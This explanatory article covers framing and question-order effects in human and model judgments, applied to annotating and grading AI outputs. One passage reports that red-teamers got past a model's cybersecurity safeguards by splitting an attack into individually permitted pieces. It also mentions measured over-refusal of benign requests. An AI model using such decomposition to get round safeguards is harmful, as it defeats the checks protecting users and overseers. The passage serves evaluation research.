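# Framing and question-order effects when people or models judge AI behavior

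## What are framing and question-order effects, and who judges AI outputs?

A framing effect occurs when describing the same thing, or asking the same question, in different words changes someone's judgment. A question-order effect occurs when the answer to a question depends on which question came before it. Psychologists and pollsters documented both effects long before chatbots existed, mostly in people's judgments of gambles, policies and politicians. Both matter for artificial intelligence because developers regularly rely on judgments of whether their systems' outputs are helpful, harmful, honest or safe, and someone has to choose the wording and order of the questions used to collect those judgments.

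### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). University students answered a short classroom questionnaire about a coming epidemic in the United States that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain outcome of Program A and 28% chose the gamble of Program B.

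A second group, of 155 people, read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain outcome and 78% chose the gamble.

Programs A and C are the same, since saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400, and so are Programs B and D. Support for the sure option fell by 50 points because the second wording described deaths instead of lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In *Reference-Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) replicated it in a preregistered study of 630 online participants, where 82% chose the sure option in the lives-saved version and 37% chose it in the lives-lost version. Each participant saw only one version, so the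 study can't identify which individuals would have switched, but random assignment implies that at least 45 in every 100 would have.

The students in the disease problem chose between policies with exact probabilities, whereas an annotator reading an AI answer seldom has any. The problem shows that wording can reverse a majority preference, but it doesn't show how often this happens in judgments of AI outputs.

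### The Clinton and Gore poll

On September 6–7, 1997, the Gallup polling organization asked 1,002 people whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then US president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first.

| | When the question came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
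| Clinton is honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest and trustworthy | 68% | 60% |

Gore led Clinton by 18 points when each man's rating came from people asked about him first, and by 3 when it came from people asked about him second. Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023) cite the poll in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* because it violates a basic assumption of classical probability. Under that assumption, the people who trust Clinton form a fixed set, and asking them about Gore should not change who belongs to it. Each half of the poll had about 500 people, so the shifts of seven and eight points in the two men's ratings are a little over twice the standard error. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain.

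*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that the probability of a respondent trusting exactly one of the two men was 0.221 in one question order and 0.225 in the other. A check that counted only how often the two answers disagreed would have missed the question-order effect.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that ibuprofen hasn't helped their headache and asks whether they can also take acetaminophen. The chatbot replies that most adults can take both, and gives the correct daily maximum for each. It doesn't mention that heavy drinkers and people with liver disease may need a lower limit for acetaminophen. The answer is useful but risky for some readers. When a judge evaluates it, the person who sets up the evaluation can vary four things without changing the answer's wording.

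| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "Is this answer safe?" | "Is this answer unsafe?" |
| Order of questions | "How useful is it?", then "How risky is it?" | "How risky is it?", then "How useful is it?" |
| Order of evidence | A reviewer's note opens with the correct doses and ends with the missing warning | The same note opens with the missing warning |
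| Order of answer options | "Safe", "borderline", "unsafe" | "Unsafe", "borderline", "safe" |

A consistent judge who answers yes to "Is this answer safe?" must answer no to "Is this answer unsafe?". Survey researchers call the tendency to say yes whatever the question asks acquiescence, and judges who have it will break that rule. Subtler changes in wording can also change answers. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* cites a 2005 survey in which 51% favored letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but 44% favored letting doctors assist such patients "in committing suicide".

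When a rewording adds a new consideration, a change of answer is reasonable and isn't a framing effect. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% favored military action in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Similarly, "Is this answer safe for someone with liver disease?" is a different question about the acetaminophen advice, so a judge who answers it differently isn't being inconsistent.

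An earlier question can bring the answers to two questions closer together, as with Clinton and Gore, or push them further apart. Pollsters call the first effect assimilation and the second contrast. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they had just been asked about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. Approval of Bush was about the same whichever question came first. A month earlier, 81% said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama when they had just been asked about cooperation by Democratic leaders, compared with 66% when they had not. Asking about usefulness first might therefore make the missing liver warning look worse, or it might make the judge more forgiving. Polls have found effects in both directions, so the effect has to be measured for each pair of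 questions.

Evidence order is the sequence in which a judge learns the facts before answering a single question. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes experiments by Yearsley and Trueblood in which people rated a political candidate's chance of the nomination higher if they learned of a win after a loss than if they learned of the win first. This is a recency effect, in which later information gets more weight. Giving more weight to earlier information is called a primacy effect. The phrase "benefits before harms" can mean either asking about benefits first or presenting them first, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

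The order of answer options can also affect which one people choose. Pew's guide reports that people on the telephone tend to pick options near the end of the list, while people reading for themselves tend to pick from the top, so Pew shuffles many of its lists. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys and found mostly recency effects, in which people favor the later option. These effects were strongest when the question was hard to follow. When the options are two AI answers labeled A and B, a tendency to favor one because of its place is called position bias. In this case, the order of evidence and the order of options change together, because the judge reads the answers in the order the choice lists them.

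### Who does the judging

Paid annotators do much of the work of reading and labeling AI outputs. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as typically crowdsourced workers. The AI company Anthropic hires such workers through outside platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety, and try to make its models misbehave, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Records of which output a judge prefers are called preference data. Some datasets judge benefit and harm separately. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF, which appears in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), has 83,000 preference entries with labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Those two labels could easily conflict on the acetaminophen answer, and an annotator who gives both must give one first.

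Members of the public also judge AI. Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better, so the user briefly acts as an unpaid annotator. Pollsters ask broader questions, such as whether people trust chatbots or expect AI to do more good than harm. Those polls closely resemble the Gallup experiment in method, but they measure attitudes to a technology, which are less specific than a verdict on one answer.

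Red-teamers attack an AI system to find its faults, and the usual summary of their work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced harmful output. Deciding which attempts count takes judgment. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Claude Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into pieces that the policy would allow individually. Six of those ten sessions yielded no working exploit, and the other four needed a second, weaker model to complete one. The number of breaks could be eleven, four or none, depending on the criterion used to judge the transcripts.

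The fourth kind of judge is a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: pointwise scoring, pairwise comparison and reference-guided scoring. It prints sample instructions for the first two. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response, writes out its reasoning, and then rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses based on helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. Neither list of criteria mentions harm, so the acetaminophen answer might do very well on both. In reference-guided scoring, the judge rates a response against a reference answer. Pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes, while single scores suit tasks that need an absolute grade, such as marking against a rubric.

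Model judges can score far more transcripts than people can. For its behavioral audit, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions per model, in which one AI probes another in simulated scenarios. A separate judge model then scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for sexual content. If the judge scores all the dimensions in a single prompt, earlier scores might influence later ones, much as asking about Clinton first influenced ratings of Gore.

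### What happens to the verdicts

Some verdicts go into training. The reason, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, is that nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an AI model, so developers use preference data as a stand-in. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual loop. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score *r* that predicts their choices:

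P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores.

The formula shows how a framing effect would affect the reward model. If annotators split evenly between a cautious answer and a blunt one, the reward model should learn a gap of zero. If a change in the instructions raises the cautious answer's share to 60%, the gap becomes the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4, and training will push toward caution although neither answer has changed. Model judges can have a similar influence where they do the grading. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra lists the company's grading during reinforcement learning among the places where it made alignment improvements.

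Other verdicts inform the decision to release a model. Anthropic states that its external testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, and it publishes both how often a model's responses to harmful requests were harmless and how often the model refused benign requests. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. The differences between models can be small. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many failed responses had actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. This is a real example of the acetaminophen problem, and a grader with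 a differently worded rubric could have passed the response.

The evidence concerns how far, and in which direction, a verdict moves when the output stays the same and only the way the question is asked changes. Direction matters as much as size because random errors in both directions largely cancel over thousands of labels, while a consistent bias toward "safe" or "harmful" does not average out. A bias that affects two models equally does little harm to a comparison between them. A bias can do much more harm when a score has to clear a fixed threshold, or when verdicts on one model's style of answer are more sensitive to the question's wording than verdicts on the other's.

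## Do people judge differently when benefits come before harms?

The order sometimes changes people's judgments, but not always in the same direction. Most of the direct experiments come from medicine, where a doctor or leaflet has to mention either the benefits or the risks of a treatment first. Nearly all measure evidence-order effects. Experiments that ask some people to rate benefits first and others to rate harms first are much rarer.

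### Aspirin, surgery and tamoxifen

In *Presenting Risks and Benefits to Patients*, Bergus, Levin and Elstein (2002) recruited 685 people aged 18 to 70 in the waiting rooms of primary care doctors at an academic health center. Each person read one of six brochures about treating carotid artery disease, a disease of the neck arteries that supply the brain. Each brochure described one of three treatments, with either the benefits or the risks first. Aspirin had low risk and low benefit, carotid endarterectomy (an operation to clear the artery) had high risk and high benefit, and a bypass operation had high risk and unknown benefit. Patients rated how favorably they saw the treatment from 0 to 100 and indicated whether they would consent to it.

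Patients rated aspirin lower after reading a brochure about it than before, whether the brochure put the risks or the benefits last. Ratings fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the risks came last and by 5.2 points when the benefits came last (P = .02), a recency effect of 5.7 points.

Patients who read the benefits last were also more willing to take the aspirin, with an odds ratio of 2.27 (P = .04). An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages, so this doesn't mean they were twice as likely to be willing. For instance, if 80% of them were willing (odds of 4 to 1), the ratio would imply that about 64% of patients who read the risks last were willing (odds of about 1.8 to 1).

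Bergus and colleagues found no effect of order for the two operations. They concluded that order matters for low-risk treatments and found no sign that it matters for high-risk ones, whatever the benefit. But with roughly 230 patients per treatment, they could have missed a smaller effect for the operations.

A second trial found an order effect in the same direction for a different drug. In *Testing Whether Decision Aids Introduce Cognitive Biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) studied 663 women at high risk of breast cancer. The women used a decision aid that explained the risks and benefits of taking tamoxifen to prevent a first cancer. The researchers varied several features of the aid at once, including the order of risks and benefits. Women who learned about the risks first thought more favorably of tamoxifen than women who learned about the benefits first.

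The order effect disappeared among women who were also told their chances of getting other diseases (competing health risks). One plausible reason is that they could compare tamoxifen's risks with these figures, which were a steadier reference than whatever they had read last.

### Results in the opposite direction

In the same year as the aspirin trial, a letter to the *Medical Journal of Australia* titled *"Order Effect" in the Provision of Medication Information* reported the opposite result. De Almeida Neto, Chen and Chan (2002) gave 804 university students a description of a fictitious diabetes drug. One version listed the drug's effectiveness at lowering sugar levels first, then better mood and energy, then possible nausea and headache. The other version listed the same facts in reverse order.

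| Rating from 1 to 7 | Benefits first (403 students) | Side effects first (401 students) |
|---|---|---|
| How good the drug is | 4.43 | 3.70 |
| Likelihood of taking it | 4.23 | 3.54 |

Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (P < .001). The first was about half a standard deviation, a large shift for a text of three or four short sentences. This is a primacy effect, and de Almeida Neto and colleagues suggested that doctors and pharmacists might do well to discuss a drug's benefits before its side effects. A doctor who relied on the aspirin trial and wanted patients to accept the drug would instead discuss the side effects first.

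Fraenkel, Stolar and colleagues (2017), in *Subjective Numeracy and the Influence of Order and Amount of Audible Information*, also found that patients judged a medication more favorably when they heard about its benefits first. They played each of 389 patients one of five versions of a description of a new medication. Each patient then chose one of three statements: the risks outweigh the benefits, the two balance, or the benefits outweigh the risks. Patients were more likely to choose "the benefits outweigh the risks" when a short account of the benefits came before a long account of the side effects than when the side effects came first.

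The short-then-long version also did better than a version with more information about benefits and one that placed the side effects between two mentions of benefits. These two comparisons also change the amount or repetition of information, so only the first of the three tests order alone. All three advantages appeared only among patients with average or higher subjective numeracy, which is how good people believe they are with numbers. Fraenkel and colleagues described the result as needing confirmation.

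### Watching people read

The brochures and recordings controlled what people learned first, but when a page or screen shows everything at once, readers can choose their own order. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018), in *Understanding the Effect of Information Presentation Order and Orientation on Information Search*, tested whether presentation order still matters when readers have that choice. They ran two studies at the University of Essex, with 108 and 44 students. Every student considered four low-risk treatments: aspirin, statins, ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure, and anticoagulants for a blood clot.

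For each treatment, a table listed three risks and three benefits of similar length. The benefits appeared either first or second, and the two lists were either side by side or one above the other. Students then answered six questions on seven-point scales, including whether they would choose the treatment and how much the side effects concerned them. Heard and colleagues averaged the answers into one score.

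In the second study, a camera tracked the students' eyes. The researchers numbered each student's fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and calculated an order score:

order score = 2 × (median rank of benefit fixations − median rank of risk fixations) / number of fixations

A score of −1 means that someone read all the benefits before any of the risks, and +1 means the reverse. If a student looks at benefits, benefits, risks, risks, benefits and risks, the median ranks are 2 for benefits and 4 for risks, so the score is 2 × (2 − 4) / 6, or about −0.67. The students' average scores were about 0.88 from zero when one list was above the other and 0.71 when the lists were side by side. Although students were free to switch between lists, most finished one before starting the other, and they usually began with the one at the top or on the left.

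The order also changed how long students spent on each list. They divided their time about equally when the benefits came first, but spent about 60% of it on the risks when the risks came first. Heard and colleagues suggested that people find it hard to turn away from bad news once they have started on it.

These changes in reading barely affected the verdicts. Across the two studies and four treatments, order had a significant effect in one of eight tests, for ACE inhibitors in the first study (P = .006). This is weak evidence, because eight independent tests would produce a result that strong about 5% of the time even if order had no effect. When the first study's treatments were combined, order had no significant effect (P = .504). After adjustment for reading order and switching between lists, students who spent a larger share of their time on the benefits rated treatments slightly higher,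 by 0.02 points per percentage point of time. At that rate, the ten-percentage-point change in reading time would correspond to ratings about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale when benefits came first.

Each test in the first study had about 54 students per order. A test of that size would detect an effect as large as the one for the fictitious diabetes drug about four times in five, but would usually miss a small effect.

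### Genetically modified food

Outside medicine, *Two-Sided Messages in GM Food News* (Norman, Blessing and Myrick, 2025) reports an online experiment on genetically modified food. Participants read an article that gave the risks before the benefits, one that gave the benefits before the risks, or one on an unrelated topic. The order had no significant effect on overall attitudes or on positive emotions.

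People who read the risks first were angrier than people who read the unrelated article. This doesn't show that the order caused the anger, because almost any article about the risks of food might annoy people more than an article about something else. Isolating the effect of order requires comparing the two food articles. Norman and colleagues also asked readers what they had thought about while reading, and many mentioned distrust of scientists, labeling and the purpose of modifying food. Readers who already hold opinions like these may be less influenced by the order than patients reading about an unfamiliar drug.

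### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | What people judged | Order that produced more favorable views |
|---|---|---|
| Bergus and colleagues | Aspirin | Benefits last |
| Bergus and colleagues | Two operations | No difference found |
| Ubel and colleagues | Tamoxifen | Benefits last, unless women also saw competing risks |
| De Almeida Neto and colleagues | Fictitious diabetes drug | Benefits first |
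| Fraenkel and colleagues | New medication, described aloud | Benefits first, for patients comfortable with numbers |
| Heard and colleagues | Four low-risk treatments | No consistent difference |
| Norman and colleagues | Genetically modified food | No difference found |

Heard and colleagues offered three reasons why they didn't reproduce the aspirin result. One is that the aspirin brochure gave the benefit, a lower risk of stroke, one sentence but listed four side effects, so patients who read the risks last finished with the longer part. This difference in length can't be the whole explanation, because Fraenkel's patients liked the medication best when the long list of side effects came at the end.

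Another possible reason is that the aspirin patients rated the treatment before they read about it. In a 1992 review of order effects, Hogarth and Einhorn found that recency is more common when people revise an opinion step by step, and primacy when they give an opinion only at the end. People who have already given a rating adjust it as they read each new block of information, while people who haven't may use the first block as their starting point. This fits the aspirin trial, as well as the experiments with the fictitious drug and the recorded description, which people judged only afterwards. It fits the tamoxifen trial less well, because the women answered questions after working through the guide and still favored the drug more when the benefits came last. None of these experiments varied whether people gave an initial rating, so the explanation relies on comparing studies that also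 differ in drug, format and participants.

The third reason is that six short facts are easy to keep in mind at once. Heard and colleagues expected order to matter more for longer and more complicated choices. The diabetes drug doesn't fit this explanation well, since its description was even shorter than their tables and produced the clearest effect.

### Changing the order of the questions

No published experiment in medicine or on AI appears to directly compare people who rated benefits before risks with people who rated them in the reverse order. It is therefore impossible to check whether question order and evidence order have similar effects.

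In the nearest published test involving AI, from *The Efficiency-Gain Illusion* (2026), participants predicted how much time and effort tasks would take, with and without AI assistance. Half predicted effort first and half predicted time first. The order did not significantly affect predictions of effort, or predictions of time for work with AI. People who predicted effort first gave longer time estimates for unaided work than those who predicted time first (P < .05), but the overall effect of order on predicted time was not significant (P = .08).

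One significant result among half a dozen comparisons is weak evidence of an order effect, and the researchers concluded that their findings held in either order. Time and effort are also both costs, and thinking about a benefit might change how someone sees a harm even if thinking about one cost doesn't change how they see another.

### Pew's survey on the benefits and risks of AI

The Pew Research Center has already collected data for a better test. In June 2025, it surveyed 5,023 US adults about AI. The questionnaire for *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025) asked them to rate "the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) for society as a whole" from very high to very low, and to rate the risks in the same words. Pew randomized which rating came first and recorded the order for each person. It also reversed the answer options for some people, always using the same direction for both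 ratings, so that the order of options would not be confused with the order of questions.

Pew also randomly split the sample into two forms, which complicates the design. It asked people who rated the benefits high or low on Form 1, and people who rated the risks high or low on Form 2, to give their main reason in their own words. Each explanation came directly after the rating it concerned, which produced four sequences.

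| | Form 1 | Form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits first | Rate benefits, explain, rate risks | Rate benefits, rate risks, explain |
| Risks first | Rate risks, rate benefits, explain | Rate risks, explain, rate benefits |

Form 2 has the cleanest test for risk ratings, since people rated the risks either first or directly after rating the benefits. Form 1 has the matching test for benefit ratings. The other comparisons would show whether writing a reason strengthens the effect of an earlier question. For instance, someone who has just typed a sentence about curing diseases might rate the risks differently from someone who has only ticked "high".

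The survey is large enough to detect effects as large as the seven- and eight-point shifts in the Clinton and Gore poll. Pew Research Center (2025) reports a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the full sample. The margin is about 3.2 points for a difference between two random halves and about 4.5 points for a difference between two of the four sequences.

Apparently no one has published a comparison of the two orders, but anyone with the data file could compute one. Pew Research Center has made such comparisons on other subjects. In one survey, it asked whether it was more important to maintain Social Security and Medicare benefits or to reduce the deficit. Among people who got this question before similar ones about military spending and aid to the poor, 63% chose to maintain benefits, compared with 72% of those who got it later. The pattern was similar for the other two questions.

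New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) reports that in the combined AI results, 57% of people rated the risks high and 25% rated the benefits high. An order effect is very unlikely to reverse a gap of 32 points. Even if each figure differed by ten points between the two orders, in the least favorable direction, risks would still lead by more than 20 points in both. But a survey that always asked about benefits first might still report a noticeably different gap from one that always asked about risks first.

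Pew Research Center also reports that 15% of people rated both the risks and the benefits high. If the two ratings were unrelated, the expected share would be 57% of 25%, or about 14%. This is a little surprising because, under the affect heuristic, one overall feeling drives both judgments, so people who see high benefits should see lower risks. However, the combined figures can't rule out an order effect, because opposite effects among people who rated benefits first and those who rated risks first could cancel out.

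Like other polls about AI, the survey measures attitudes to the technology, not judgments of particular answers. Pew also asked everyone several other questions about AI before the two ratings, including whether its growing use made them more excited or more concerned, and how much they worried that people would lose abilities because of it. Those who rated the benefits first had therefore already thought about harms, which could make any order effect smaller than it would be at the start of a survey.

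### Predictions for AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have varied the order of benefits and harms while people judged specific AI outputs. Researchers have varied the order of labels in hate-speech annotation, but those labels concern only harm. Predictions about annotators therefore have to rely on studies of patients and students, who read or heard prepared summaries and usually judged a treatment as if they might take it themselves. An annotator normally reads the output itself, judges it on behalf of strangers, and may have to notice a harm that nobody has listed, such as the missing liver warning in the acetaminophen answer.

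Suppose a reviewer's note on that answer mentions both the correct doses and the missing warning. If annotators rate the answer before and after reading the note, they are in much the same position as the aspirin patients, so their ratings should fall more when the note ends with the missing warning. If they rate the answer only once, after reading the note, the studies of the fictitious drug and the recorded description suggest that they would rate it higher when the note opens with the correct doses. But the results from Heard's students suggest that the order might make no difference.

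When order has an effect, it should matter most for borderline outputs. If annotators' ratings followed a bell curve and half of the annotators would pass an answer with its harms first, about 70% would pass it with its benefits first, assuming ratings rose by as much as they did for the fictitious drug. If 98% would have passed it anyway, the same shift would add less than two percentage points. An average over thousands of mostly easy cases could therefore hide a large effect on the few borderline ones.

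The evidence gives no reason to expect a question-order effect in one direction rather than the other. Testing for one would take little extra work, because annotators for datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF already label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Researchers would only need to randomize which label annotators give first and record the order, as Pew did.

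## Why does an earlier question or a change of words move a person's judgment?

Psychologists have several explanations for order effects. Some imply that an annotator who thinks about an answer's benefits first will see its harms as smaller, while others imply the opposite. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an output with both benefits and harms, such as the acetaminophen answer that omits the liver warning.

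| Explanation | Benefits first | Harms first |
|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic: one overall feeling drives both ratings | Lower harm ratings | Lower benefit ratings |
| Query theory: the first search for reasons hampers the second | More favorable verdict | Less favorable verdict |
| Assimilation: the first answer carries over into the second | Lower harm ratings | Lower benefit ratings |
| Contrast: the second answer moves away from the first | Higher harm ratings | Higher benefit ratings |
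| Belief adjustment, with a verdict after each item | Less favorable final verdict | More favorable final verdict |
| Belief adjustment, with one verdict at the end | More favorable verdict, if the material is short and simple | Less favorable verdict, if the material is short and simple |

Belief adjustment concerns the order of evidence, while the other explanations mainly concern the order of questions. Query theory could cover both, since either a question or a paragraph can prompt someone to look for benefits or harms.

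### One feeling behind two ratings

Affect here means a quick sense that something is good or bad. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people consult this feeling when asked how risky or beneficial something is, because that is easier than weighing the evidence. They wanted to explain why people who see large benefits in a technology usually see small risks in it. This is puzzling because risk and benefit should tend to rise together in the real world, since societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

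Their first experiment tested whether haste strengthens this pattern. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds per rating, and the rest had no time limit. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a borderline statistically significant difference. The largest change was for alcoholic drinks. Hurried students who saw more benefit in them tended to see much less risk (−0.71), but unhurried students showed almost no such relationship (0.07). The researchers also randomly assigned students to rate all the risks first or all the benefits first, but they don't report a comparison of the two groups.

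In the second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered either risks or benefits, but not both. For example, one group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, but nothing about its benefits. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, standardized changes in the rating that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other rating.

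Individual results varied a lot around these averages. A text moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31%, and moved the opposite way 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people and found correlations of −0.87 in a US sample and −0.84 in a British one. Texts about risk changed ratings more than texts about benefits did. Reading that the risks were high lowered benefit ratings by 1.01 points, while reading that the benefits were large lowered risk ratings by 0.62. Reading that the risks were low raised benefit ratings by 0.74, but reading that the benefits were small did not raise risk ratings.

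If being asked about harms affects people the way reading about harms does, rating harms first should change benefit ratings more than rating benefits first changes harm ratings. The effect would probably be smaller than in these experiments, because a question reminds people of what they know without telling them anything new. Efendic and colleagues asked their two rating questions in random order and posted their data, so someone may be able to check this for the three technologies.

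Neither study establishes that feelings are the cause. Efendic and colleagues point out that people might reason from one rating to the other, or simply take "risky" to mean "bad". Both studies also asked about whole technologies, which is closer to Pew's questions about AI in general than to a rating of one answer. An annotator can see the answer and so has less need of a general impression, but might still rely on one when short of time.

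### Reasons that crowd each other out

*Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) proposed query theory, which explains order effects through memory. In this theory, a person judging an object silently asks themselves questions one at a time, such as what is good about it and what is bad about it. Recalling answers to the first question makes opposing answers harder to recall, which psychologists call output interference. The person therefore finds more reasons on whichever side came first, and their judgment reflects that imbalance.

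Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on the endowment effect. People who have just received a coffee mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as other people need to choose cash over the same mug. The usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Johnson and colleagues suggested instead that owners look first for reasons to keep the mug, while choosers look first for reasons to take the money. They asked participants to list their thoughts while deciding. Owners and choosers listed different thoughts, and these predicted the prices they set.

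The researchers then reversed the order of the queries, so that owners listed reasons for taking the money before reasons for keeping the mug, and choosers did the opposite. This eliminated the endowment effect. In another experiment, changing the order of the queries produced a similar gap in prices among people who didn't own the object.

These experiments are much like asking about benefits before harms, because the researchers changed only the order of two questions. But a mug has no correct price, whereas an annotator who misses the risk to people with liver disease has made a mistake.

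Unlike the affect heuristic, query theory predicts that annotators who look for benefits first will be able to name fewer harms. Asking them to list what they noticed would test this directly. Pew's AI survey allows a rougher test. If query theory is right, people who had to explain why they saw large benefits before rating the risks should rate them lower than similar people who went straight to the risk question.

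The effect should be strongest for omissions. An annotator who has forgotten a harmful sentence can reread it, but if the answer doesn't say that some people, such as those with liver disease, need a lower dose, the annotator has to remember this without a prompt. Looking for the answer's good points could make that harder.

### Assimilation and contrast

A small change to a questionnaire can decide whether an earlier question produces assimilation or contrast. Schwarz, Strack and Mai showed this in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (1991) by asking people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question came first. People had just been thinking about their marriage, so it weighed heavily when they judged their lives.

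Other respondents also got the marriage question first, but after an introduction announcing that both questions were coming. For them, the correlation fell to 0.18, which means marital satisfaction accounted for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with about 45% without the introduction. Schwarz and colleagues attributed the drop to the conversational rule against repeating what the listener already knows. Once people saw the two questions as a pair, they took the second to mean "Apart from your marriage, how is your life?"

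Many annotation forms could create the same ambiguity. Suppose a form asks how harmful an answer is and then how good it is overall, and the answer lacks a needed warning. One annotator might give the missing warning extra weight in the overall score because they have just thought about it. Another might leave it out of that score because they have already reported it. The second annotator's overall score would then measure something closer to quality apart from harm, even though it would look like a summary.

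People have less reason to subtract the first answer from the second when they rate benefit and harm, because neither is part of the other. Contrast could still arise if the first answer sets a standard. For example, an annotator who has just praised the precise doses might find the missing warning especially careless.

*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) offers another reason why the direction of the effect might vary. In its model, order effects occur because a respondent already believes that the answers to two questions are correlated, so considering the first changes what they expect the second answer to be. An annotator who thinks that careful writers produce answers that are both useful and safe would lower the harm rating after noticing how useful an answer was. But if the user had asked how to make a poison, the useful details would also be the dangerous ones, so noticing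 them should raise the harm rating. A test that mixed medical advice with requests for weapons could therefore find no average effect even if order mattered for both.

The model doesn't explain why, in the Clinton and Gore poll, the share of people who trusted exactly one of the two men was almost identical in both question orders.

### Updating an opinion one item at a time

The belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), treats an opinion as a number that changes with each piece of evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the general formula, which in slightly different notation is:

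Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(xₖ) − R)

Here Sₖ is the opinion after item *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the strength of the item. R is the reference point that separates favorable items from unfavorable ones, and is 0 in the example below. The weight wₖ depends on the current opinion:

- for a favorable item, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁)
- for an unfavorable item, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁

The numbers α and β measure a person's sensitivity to bad and good news, respectively, and 1 is full sensitivity. Good news raises the person's opinion by a fraction of its distance to 1, while bad news lowers it by a fraction of its current value.

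Suppose an annotator's judgment starts at 0.5 on a scale where 1 means entirely acceptable. A reviewer notes that the doses are correct (strength +0.6) and that the liver warning is missing (strength −0.6). If the annotator is fully sensitive to both items, their order determines whether the judgment ends above or below 0.5.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
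| Unfavorable first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

This is a recency effect. The missing warning lowers the annotator's opinion of the answer by 0.48 points when that opinion is already high, but by only 0.30 at the start. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same disconfirming information has more impact when the anchor, here the current opinion, is larger. Hogarth and Einhorn called this a contrast effect, meaning a contrast between new evidence and a current opinion rather than between the answers to two survey questions.

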